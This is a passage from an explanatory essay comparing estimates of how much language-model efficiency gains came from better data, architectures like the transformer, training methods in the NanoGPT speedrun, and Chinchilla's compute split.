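| Training data | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7 | 1.24 |

Patel and Han summarize this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. Because compute multipliers multiply together, the natural way to divide the total is on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, data account for about 66 percent of the progress and models for 34 percent, so the ratio does not mean that data account for more than three-quarters. This division assumes that the two gains are independent, and Patel and Han found that they mostly are.

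The 12.0 probably reflects the content of the datasets more than their size. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has that much text without repeats. Size would also matter for larger models. At the same ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 140 billion tokens, or more than 15 passes through OpenWebText. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of newer datasets, that they have enough text for much larger runs.

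Patel and Han also left out much of what Millidge meant by better data. He was writing about synthetic problems and expert-written answers as well as cleaner web pages, and they did not investigate whether synthetic data can usefully extend a dataset. Their result supports his claim about pretraining, but they did not test his explanation for the rapid gains in mathematics and programming.

### How much depends on the benchmarks

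Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of losses because their models had learned from different text, which in their view made the losses incomparable. They acknowledge that benchmark scores are noisier. If, for example, the score rose by 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, an error of one point would change a multiplier by a factor of about 1.6, so a measured 3.7 could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.9. Repeated runs reduce this kind of error, but they can't correct for a set of benchmarks that favors one dataset over another.

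The Pile, a 2020 collection that mixes web pages with sources such as academic papers and computer code, is an example of this. Models trained on it are at a disadvantage on OLMES, because easy multiple-choice questions make little use of what a model learns from code or technical papers. Yet in the experiment by Gao, Biderman and colleagues described earlier, the Pile's mixture of sources greatly improved a model's predictions of Wikipedia text. A test of programming or scientific knowledge might rank the seven datasets differently, which would change the multiplier for data.

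The newest dataset may also have an advantage on any test of this kind. OpenWebText contains pages chosen by Reddit votes, while UltraFineWeb contains pages chosen for their expected effect on model performance. If the benchmarks used to choose those pages resemble the ones in OLMES, part of the 12.0 comes from a closer match to the test. Millidge would still call this better data, because he defines quality by the tasks people care about, but the 12.0 may overstate how much better the models are in general.

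Patel and Han could instead have measured every model's loss on one shared text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends such a measure for comparing developers. It reports that the log perplexity of the company's models on its main evaluation text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. This measure avoids the problem of benchmarks becoming too easy, but it would not have given Patel and Han a neutral test either. OpenAI's evaluation text comes from its own codebase, so a dataset with plenty of code would have an advantage on it.

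Progress has also changed since the period the experiment covers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's loss on this text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss figures alone do not show whether data, models or compute caused the change, and a breakdown of the gains from 2019 to 2025 may not apply to the more recent ones.

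### What the experiment could miss about models

Some choices in the experiment probably lower the estimate for model recipes. A shared tokenizer makes the comparison cleaner, but excludes any gain from better tokenizers. The short questions don't test the ability to use long documents, which much architecture research aimed to improve. The effect of limited tuning is harder to predict. Designers usually choose a recipe's settings for a much larger model than those in the experiment. The estimate of 3.7 is too low if the newer recipes suffered more from the change in size, and too high if GPT-2's recipe did.

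Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered much less than data. They think this research was valuable mainly because it enabled developers to use more compute. As models and computing clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down drastically, and much of the research went into preventing this. They link to another essay on Millidge's blog, *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which gives several examples.

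One is QK norm. When a model processes a token, it scores how relevant each earlier token is, and it needs large differences between scores to concentrate on a few tokens. In large models, the scores can grow so much that training becomes unstable. QK norm rescales the values from which the model calculates the scores. Millidge says this has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for stable training in large ones. A run of 10^19 FLOP would therefore show almost no benefit. He could call QK norm a minor improvement in 2025 and an underappreciated one a year later because the first judgment was about performance and the second was about the ability to train large models.

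Mixture-of-experts models are another example. They use only some of their parameters for each token, so a developer can add parameters without a matching increase in compute. Millidge puts the largest of these models at about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest models that use every parameter. Other innovations do not affect a compute multiplier at any scale. FlashAttention, for example, makes training faster and cheaper by moving less data in and out of memory when computing attention. A measure based on FLOP does not capture this gain, because the model's predictions stay the same and the number of operations does not fall.

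Millidge adds that the limits of an older recipe usually begin as small inefficiencies that get worse as models grow, so a small experiment may detect only a small part of the benefit of a newer recipe.

The gain from data could change in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model can learn what is useful from a mixture of good and bad text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it. This is a greater problem for leading models, which Patel and Han say are trained on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla law recommends. Chinchilla itself used nearly 60,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment, so both multipliers could change a lot at larger scales.

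The small total gain is a further reason to think that something is missing at this scale. If the two gains are independent, together they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below Ho and colleagues' central estimates of 3 and 6 times a year, and far below the million-fold gain that Ho found hard to explain. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different tests and Patel and Han's baseline already includes the move to the transformer. But even if data account for two-thirds of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment, the larger historical estimates remain mostly unexplained.

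## The view that architectures whose gains grow with compute account for most of it

The gains missing from Patel and Han's small training runs could come from innovations that help large runs much more than small ones. Such gains are scale-dependent, meaning the innovation's compute multiplier changes with the amount of training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that two changes of this kind explain most of the progress in language models up to 2023. The larger is the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token directly. Transformers appeared in 2017 and soon replaced LSTMs.

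The paper tries to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023. Every model in its experiments trained on the same sample of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and used GPT-2's tokenizer, so better data could not have contributed to any of the gains the paper measured.

### Small gains from most changes

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a model at a time. They replaced a small modern transformer's activation function, method of representing word order, normalization, learning-rate schedule or optimizer with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed validation loss.

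Switching between common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Newer activation functions and representations of word order reduced compute slightly. Changes to normalization and the optimizer reduced it more, but each by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, which is less than the product of the separate gains.

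For innovations they could not test properly, the researchers used estimates from other papers. These put the gains at a factor of about 2 from mixture-of-experts models, 1.68 from better tokenizers and at most 3 from better data. Multiplying these by the gains the researchers measured themselves gives about 80, which leaves a factor of more than 250 unexplained at this small scale.

Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 for model recipes is consistent with this. Both experiments suggest that later changes to the transformer save only a modest amount of compute in small runs.

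### How a difference in slope becomes a large multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate in the same way for both. From each loss they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss of an ideal predictor on this text, and fitted a curve to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upward. With C as training compute, the fitted curves are

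transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. Ten times more compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.9 by about 19 percent for the transformer and about 14 percent for the LSTM. The LSTM's numerator is smaller, so its loss is lower at very small compute budgets. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, after which the transformer's lead keeps growing.

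Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM, with C as the transformer's compute:

multiplier = 0.0000094 × C^0.388

The power 0.388 is 0.093/0.067 − 1. If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the multiplier would be the same at every scale. With these exponents, the multiplier rises about sixfold for every hundredfold increase in compute.

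| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 5.4 | 6 × 10^15 FLOP | 6 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 4.2 | 4 × 10^18 FLOP | 37 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 3.4 | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 220 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.9 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,300 |

The architecture and the data are the same in every row. A developer who adopted the transformer early and then only bought more computers each year would appear to make steady algorithmic progress relative to the LSTM.

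In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, only the switch from the LSTM clearly changed the scaling exponent. They built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later changes at once, and its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern transformer's. Replacing the optimizer Adam with the older method SGD also left the exponent about the same.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

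To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute that developers used for notable models in 2023. They started with an early transformer whose developer followed the advice of the time on how large to make a model for a given budget. They then added the later improvements, so their answer does not come only from the two curves above.

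| Change | Multiplier at 2023 compute | Share of the reconstructed gain (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72 percent |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16 percent |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12 percent |
| Total | 3,360 | 100 percent |

The figure of 2.6 includes the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The 3.7 comes from the move to Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and the benefit of that move also grows with compute. The move changes how developers use data, so one could reasonably count it separately from architecture.

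The total of 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but it accounts for about 81 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remainder could come from data selection, tokenizers or innovations that the experiments left out. The estimate of 22,000 could also be too high, since its uncertainty range is much wider than a factor of 6.5.

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 and a remaining gap of only 3.18. The paper's abstract on the ICML 2026 website still gives the older total. The whole difference comes from one extrapolated number, the factor for the switch from LSTMs, which was 725 in the first version and is now 352. The other two factors did not change.

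### How much room this leaves for better data

The limit of 3 for data comes mainly from a large comparison of training datasets by Li and colleagues (2024). They reported that their new dataset made training 10 times more efficient, but that most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues use the spread among common datasets as their guide. They consider the figures for data and tokenizers highly uncertain and leave both out of the total.

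Including data and tokenizers would nearly close the gap. A factor of 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenizers would raise the total from 3,360 to about 17,000. A factor of 10 for data alone would raise it to 33,600, which is more than the gain to be explained. The factor of 3 is easier to defend for this period, because Li and colleagues published their dataset only in 2024. But it describes typical datasets, and the best developers of 2023 may have had better private ones.

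Much of the apparent conflict with Patel and Han comes from measuring different periods. Their 12-fold gain from data covers 2019 to 2025 and depends on a dataset from the end of that period. Their comparison also starts after the switch to transformers, which is by far the largest item in the reconstruction. Architecture may therefore have dominated the gain from 2012 to 2023, and data may have dominated the gain from 2019 to 2025.

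### How far the curves can be trusted

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the argument extrapolates too far. In the version he discusses, the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and to less than 10^17 for LSTMs, but the conclusions extended to 10^23. He also points out that the way gains depend on scale could itself change with scale.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, because an LSTM needs much more compute to reach the same loss. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^24 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^21. That is roughly seven orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs that Ho describes. The revised paper includes somewhat larger LSTMs, but they don't shorten the extrapolation much.

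A small error in an exponent makes a large difference over such a long extrapolation. Suppose the LSTM's true exponent is 0.072 instead of 0.067, and its loss stays the same at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, a budget close to those used in the experiments. The multiplier at 10^21 FLOP is then about 390 instead of 1,300. If the exponent is 0.062, it is about 5,500. An error of 0.005 in either direction thus gives a range of about 14-fold, which is wider than the 6.5-fold gap that the reconstruction leaves unexplained.

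The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. When they turned off dropout, for example, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. By the fitted curve, an LSTM would otherwise need about eight times more compute to improve that much, although this loss lies above the range used for the fit. If better settings help more at larger scales, they could also change the exponent.

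The LSTMs had a single layer, which worked better than two at both the smallest and largest sizes tested. That is good evidence for using one layer in models with a few million parameters, but a very large LSTM might need more. The models also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. This may have understated the transformer's advantage, because its ability to look back at earlier text probably helps more on long documents.

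Other research gives mixed support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but they studied speech rather than text. Several studies of other architectures and optimizers found little change in exponents. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the transformer saved a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP. The fitted curves give about 49, within that range, if 10^19 is the LSTM's compute, but about 220 if it is the transformer's.

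There is not yet enough evidence from released models to settle the question. In 2025, Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale, assuming that compute requirements fall equally fast at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. They noted that progress might well be faster at the higher level but had too little data to test this in detail.

### Exponents from a single dataset

Gundlach and colleagues measured both exponents on C4, and exponents can differ between datasets. They compare their transformer's exponent, 0.093, with those of Porian and colleagues (2024), who used the same tokenizer and slightly different data and found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, based on different data and a different tokenizer, implies an exponent of 0.154, which is further from 0.093 than the LSTM's 0.067 is. The data may not be the main reason for this gap, because Hoffmann and colleagues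 also trained much larger models and estimated a lower floor for the loss.

The effect of using another dataset depends on how it changes the ratio of the exponents. If it raised both exponents by the same percentage, the transformer's advantage would grow just as quickly with compute. If it instead added 0.06 to each, bringing the transformer's close to 0.154, a tenfold increase in compute would multiply the advantage by 1.6 rather than 2.4. An experiment on one dataset cannot distinguish these cases.

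Better data might also steepen the curve for transformers alone. The gain from data would then grow with compute too, and no fixed factor, whether 3 or 10, would describe it. Gundlach and colleagues recognize this possibility and cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who made a model's error fall faster than a power law by carefully selecting training examples.

### Mixture-of-experts models may also gain with scale

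The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers with larger estimates, one of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. If the right figure for 2023 were 7, the reconstructed total would rise to almost 12,000, leaving a factor of less than 2 for data and everything else.

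This gain requires more text. In a comment on the paper's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a reader cites a January 2025 study that compared models using different shares of their parameters. In the reader's interpretation, a model that uses one in eight of its parameters for each token has a compute multiplier of 3 over an ordinary transformer, but needs three times as many tokens per active parameter to reach it. For a model that uses one in 32, both figures are 6. An experiment that gives these models the usual number of tokens will therefore underestimate the benefit, and a developer who has run out of new text may not get all of it.

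### Progress relative to which model?

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but never changes the method. According to the first version of the paper, the efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not grow if mixture-of-experts always doubles it.

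The share of progress that comes from data also depends on the starting point. If the full gain from the LSTM is 22,000-fold and better data contributed a factor of 3, data account for about 11 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Starting from the early transformer excludes the 352-fold gain and leaves a factor of about 63. The same improvement in data then has a share of about 27 percent. A claim that most progress came from architecture, or from data, is therefore incomplete without the reference model.

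Holding compute fixed also makes past progress look slower. Using the first version's figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing, doubling about every 7 months. For runs of 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. In these figures, almost all of the gain at 10^18 FLOP comes from the switch to transformers.

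Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the smooth historical trend may have come more from growth in compute than from a regular supply of new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past innovations mostly favored large training runs, but suggests that researchers developed them because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed compute budget, they might have put more effort into methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. In that case, the gain of 155 understates how much progress researchers could have made under a limit on compute.

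## The view that how data are used matters more than what they contain

A newer dataset can make training more efficient even if its documents are no better. If it is larger, a developer can avoid repeating text and choose a better ratio of tokens to parameters. Hans Gundlach, first author of the paper on LSTMs and transformers, argued in 2026 that these advantages explain much of what looks like a gain in data quality. He thinks better data and better use of data have together reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 10 or more at some scales since GPT-2, but he attributes only a factor of 2 to 4 to the quality of the text.

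His evidence comes from a contest in which everyone trains on the same text, and from attempts to match GPT-2 using newer text.

### A contest with fixed data

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to the contest's log, *modded-nanogpt*, the model must reach a validation loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. The first time to beat was 45 minutes, set by a program that Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2024.

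Everyone trains on FineWeb and is tested on held-out FineWeb text, so nobody can win by finding better documents. The runs are also short enough that contestants don't need to repeat text. Because the model's size is nearly fixed, much of any saving in compute has to come from training on fewer tokens. The contest therefore isolates how much better methods can get out of each new token. (In the NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by Q Labs, entrants instead seek the lowest loss from a limited amount of text.)

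METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Record 78, also from March 2026, took 85.56 seconds, according to a later METR (2026) note that covers contributions up to record 82.

The NanoGPT speedrun record fell in bursts. According to a 2025 post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

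METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7 | A faster published implementation of attention |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 | Skip connections borrowed from an image model |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 | The optimizer Muon |

The three factors multiply to about 31. Early records mostly changed the architecture, while later ones more often improved the optimizer or the low-level code that runs on the chips. By Gundlach's own classification, architecture contributed the most overall. That category includes changes such as new activation functions but not the switch to transformers, which came before GPT-2.

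### A rate of 1.6 times a year

Gundlach estimates that methods for training a GPT-2-style model became 1.61 times more efficient each year. He gets this figure by spreading the contest's roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. But contestants achieved that gain in 22 months, and over that period the rate would be about 6.5 times a year.

The longer period is the better choice if contestants were mainly applying improvements that researchers had made since 2019. METR's classification supports this, since ideas taken directly from papers and libraries produced the largest speedup. But the starting program already ran efficiently on modern chips, so the contest results leave out some of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

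A contest judged on time could also reward changes that make the chips work faster without saving any operations. Gundlach estimated the FLOP used by each record and found that such changes contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Parker Whitfill's analysis gives a 707-fold total speedup since the original GPT-2, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and other ways of using the same hardware better. But METR notes that both analyses give a rate of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year when only FLOP are counted.

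Gundlach's rate is also close to the 1.58 times a year that his earlier experiments imply for runs of about 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. He finds the match suspicious, and it is probably a coincidence, because much of the earlier gain came from replacing LSTMs. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold total gain and the contest's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. The experiments may not have included some innovations, or some of the contest's gains may come from tricks that work only on this task.

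Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to work at larger scales. For example, a learning-rate adjustment might work only at 124 million parameters. Gundlach found similar but slightly smaller gains at 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the tricks do not seem to depend on one model size. Developers have also used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. These results do not show how the full set of changes would perform in a run thousands of times larger.

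The latest records are also hard to measure. An improvement of 1 percent now saves less than a second, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. When METR had AI agents try to beat record 78, those using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the baseline when METR tested them again. This noise matters little for the 31-fold total, which is far larger.

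### Matching GPT-2 with newer text

The speedrun cannot measure the benefit of better data. For that, Gundlach uses Karpathy's replications of GPT-2, which were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb selected for educational value. He compares the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in original training, with repeats | Tokens needed with FineWeb-Edu | Apparent saving |
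|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | about 100 billion | under 10 billion | about 10 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | about 100 billion | under 30 billion | 3 to 4 times |

Each replication has as many parameters as the original, so training on a tenth of the tokens takes a tenth of the compute. This doesn't necessarily mean that each token of FineWeb-Edu is worth 3 to 10 tokens of GPT-2's text.

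But GPT-2's dataset contained only about 10 billion tokens, so training on 100 billion tokens meant about ten passes. Measured in unique tokens, the smaller replication used about as much text as the original, and the larger one used up to three times as much. If the repeated passes had not improved GPT-2, the comparison would show no gain in data quality. If they had been as useful as new text, the full factors of 10 and 3 to 4 would be due to data quality. Gundlach's estimate of 2 to 4 is a judgment that falls between these extremes, based partly on published comparisons of FineWeb with other datasets.

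The ratio of tokens to parameters was a separate problem. GPT-2 Small trained on about 800 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20. Even if all 100 billion of its training tokens had been new, a model with 430 million parameters could have reached the same loss with 10 billion new tokens and about a third of the compute, according to the Chinchilla law with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. GPT-2's dataset contained roughly 10 billion tokens, so OpenAI could in principle have saved this compute by training the larger model on a single pass through its own text.

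This example fits Gundlach's view well, but it does not explain the tenfold saving in the table, because Karpathy's replication kept the model at 124 million parameters and so did not benefit from a larger one. The ratio also matters much less for GPT-2 XL, which had about 67 tokens per parameter. The same calculation suggests that a better ratio would have saved only about 10 percent of its compute. For GPT-2 XL, repeated text is a more plausible explanation than a poor ratio.

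OpenAI did not report how many passes it made through GPT-2's text, so all these figures are uncertain. Gundlach assumes ten, but thinks the number could be three times higher or lower. With a third as many passes, the apparent saving would fall to a factor of about 3 for GPT-2 Small and almost disappear for GPT-2 XL. He also assumes that OpenAI trained the small model on as many tokens as the large one, as it later did with the different sizes of GPT-3.

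The reliance on HellaSwag is a further weakness, because FineWeb-Edu may prepare models especially well for that benchmark without being better text in general. If so, even a factor of 2 to 4 could overstate the overall improvement in quality. Gundlach accepts that data could account for most of the progress on specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Since Millidge's argument is largely about the skills that benchmarks test, the two disagree less than it first appears.

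Patel and Han's experiment is harder to reconcile with a small role for quality. They found that newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 at a scale where even their oldest dataset had enough text for a single pass, so avoiding repeats cannot explain the gain. Some of it may reflect their choice of benchmarks or their newest dataset, which came out after FineWeb-Edu. But unless these effects are large, a factor of 2 to 4 is probably too low for benchmark performance up to 2025.

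### From a gain of 30 to a gain of 300

To include data in the total, Gundlach multiplies the contest's gain of about 30 times by the factor of 10 for GPT-2 Small. This gives about 300 times over seven years, or a little over 2.2 times a year. That rate is closer than the contest's 1.6 to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of roughly 3 times a year.

On a logarithmic scale, data and their use account for about 40 percent of the 300-fold gain, and methods account for the rest. A twofold to fourfold gain from data quality would account for only 12 to 24 percent of the total. In Patel and Han's experiment, where avoiding repeats played no part, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

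The total of 300 depends on using the smaller model. With GPT-2 XL's factor of 3 to 4, it would be 90 to 120. The calculation also assumes that the savings from better methods and better data multiply in full.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 XL in 2019. Using many improvements from the speedrun, he could now exceed its average score on 22 evaluations for about $73, roughly 600 times less. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold over much of this period, which would leave a factor of about 60 for all other improvements.

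The saving in FLOP is smaller still. Karpathy's run used about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If GPT-2 XL trained on 100 billion tokens, it used about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or 21 times as much. The rest of the 60-fold saving would come mainly from better use of the hardware. The factor of 21 is well below 90 to 120, even though it includes the effects of both newer text and newer methods.

The comparison is rough, because the new run did not use every speedrun improvement and the 22 evaluations measure something different from loss on FineWeb. The true factor could also be anywhere from about 7 to 60, because the number of passes GPT-2 made over its training data is uncertain. Still, the comparison includes more than one benchmark and measures the combined gain directly. It suggests that 300 is too high for a model the size of GPT-2 XL.

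### The gain from Chinchilla's split

The best use of data also depends on how a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Their rule for the best number of parameters was

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.73

With ten times as much compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the number of tokens should grow at about the same rate, so each should increase by roughly 3.2 times.

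The Chinchilla law can be used to calculate how inefficient Kaplan's advice was. Suppose a model is u times the best size for its compute. Since C = 6ND, it has to train on u times fewer tokens than a model of the best size. The model term of the loss, A/N^a, is then smaller by a factor of u^a, and the data term, B/D^b, is larger by a factor of u^b.

At the best split, a tiny change in model size leaves the loss the same. This happens when a times the model term equals b times the data term. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit has a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, so the model term makes up 51.3 percent of the loss above E and the data term 48.7 percent. Choosing the wrong size therefore multiplies the loss above E by

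r = 0.513 × u^(−0.348) + 0.487 × u^0.366

With the best split, the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−0.178), where C is compute and 0.178 is ab/(a + b). Reducing that loss by a factor of r would take about r^5.6 times as much compute, since 1/0.178 is about 5.6. That factor is the compute multiplier for changing from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's.

| Compute with Kaplan's split | Kaplan's parameters and tokens | Chinchilla's parameters and tokens | u | r | Compute multiplier |
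|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 7.8 billion, 21 billion | 2.8 billion, 60 billion | 2.8 | 1.068 | 1.45 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 224 billion, 74 billion | 29 billion, 566 billion | 7.6 | 1.277 | 3.9 |

A developer who used Kaplan's split with 10^23 FLOP could have reached the same loss with about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP by using Chinchilla's. The multiplier grows with compute because the two rules recommend increasingly different model sizes. Near 10^19 FLOP they recommend almost the same model, so changing the split saves almost no compute.

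The result at 10^23 FLOP is close to the factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023, but it depends on the fitted constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original values, the multiplier is about 1.8 at 10^21 FLOP and 7.3 at 10^23.

It also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, which OpenAI did not do exactly even for GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, but under the rule it would have had about 520 billion parameters for the same compute. By the calculation above, switching to the best split would have reduced the compute GPT-3 needed by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about 5.5 if OpenAI had followed the rule. A historical estimate that assumes Kaplan's split therefore overstates the gain for GPT-3. Gundlach suspects that other old models used compute less efficiently than they would have under the rule, in which case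 the same assumption would understate the gain for them.

### Is a better split data progress or algorithmic progress?

Hoffmann and colleagues showed developers a better way to allocate their compute without improving the text or the design of the model. That is a reason to call the gain algorithmic, and Gundlach and colleagues counted it that way in their reconstruction of the gain up to 2023. In his analysis of the speedrun, however, Gundlach includes Chinchilla's ratio in "data progress", along with newer text and fewer repeats. Data's share could therefore be larger in the second analysis partly because the same gain is counted in a different category.

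Counting Chinchilla's improved split of compute between model size and training tokens as a data improvement makes sense because the split requires more text. At 10^23 FLOP, it requires 566 billion tokens instead of 74 billion. A developer with only 74 billion unique tokens would have to train on them nearly eight times to reach 566 billion, and would probably get only part of the benefit.

For forecasting, gains from how data are used are best counted separately from gains in data quality and model design. A developer can switch from Kaplan's split of compute between model size and data to the best one, or stop repeating text, only once, while a filter that finds better documents can keep improving. Combining all three into one yearly rate of data progress would make past savings look easier to repeat than they are.

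## Whether gains from better data last as compute grows

A stricter filter raises the average quality of a dataset but leaves less text. This does not hurt a short training run, which needs less text than the filter keeps. A run that needs more has to repeat text, and repeated text improves a model less than new text does. A filter's compute multiplier may therefore shrink as runs grow. It can even fall below 1, in which case a looser filter would have been better.

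Small experiments can easily be too short to show the effect of repeating text. Patel and Han's runs were too short to need repeated text, so their 12-fold gain from newer data may overstate how much leading models have gained from better data.

### How a classifier selects text

Most web datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text, use simple rules to filter out spam and menus, and remove duplicates. Many then use a quality classifier. As *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains, a developer collects a small set of high-quality documents and trains a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary pages. The classifier scores every page's quality by its resemblance to the chosen examples, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages.

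Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared many ways of selecting text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. A simple classifier that looks at pairs of neighboring words did best when they chose its examples carefully. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the details of the classifier. Human judgments of quality were of limited use. Their final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pool.

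*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens selected with a classifier. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Removing data can also make a dataset worse. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots of the web at once, they lost up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots. For a snapshot from 2013, a model trained on the text that remained performed worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages were more likely to appear again in later snapshots and be removed as duplicates.

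### What the DataComp-LM comparison held fixed

Li and colleagues tested datasets at five scales, from a 412-million-parameter model trained with 2 × 10^19 FLOP to a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. For ten data-selection methods, they compared results at three smaller scales with those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The correlation was 0.84 for the smallest model and 0.98 for one with 2.8 billion parameters. Methods that work well in small runs therefore tend to work well in runs that use nearly 300 times as much compute.

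But the pool of web text grew along with the runs. The smallest run trained on 8.2 billion tokens from a pool of 469 billion, and the largest trained on 276 billion from a pool of 15.7 trillion. Every run needed about 1.8 percent of its pool, so a filter that kept 2 percent left enough text to train on without repetition. The comparison shows that good filters keep their rank when the supply of text grows in step with compute, but it doesn't test what happens when the supply stays the same. A stable ranking also doesn't mean that the multipliers are stable.

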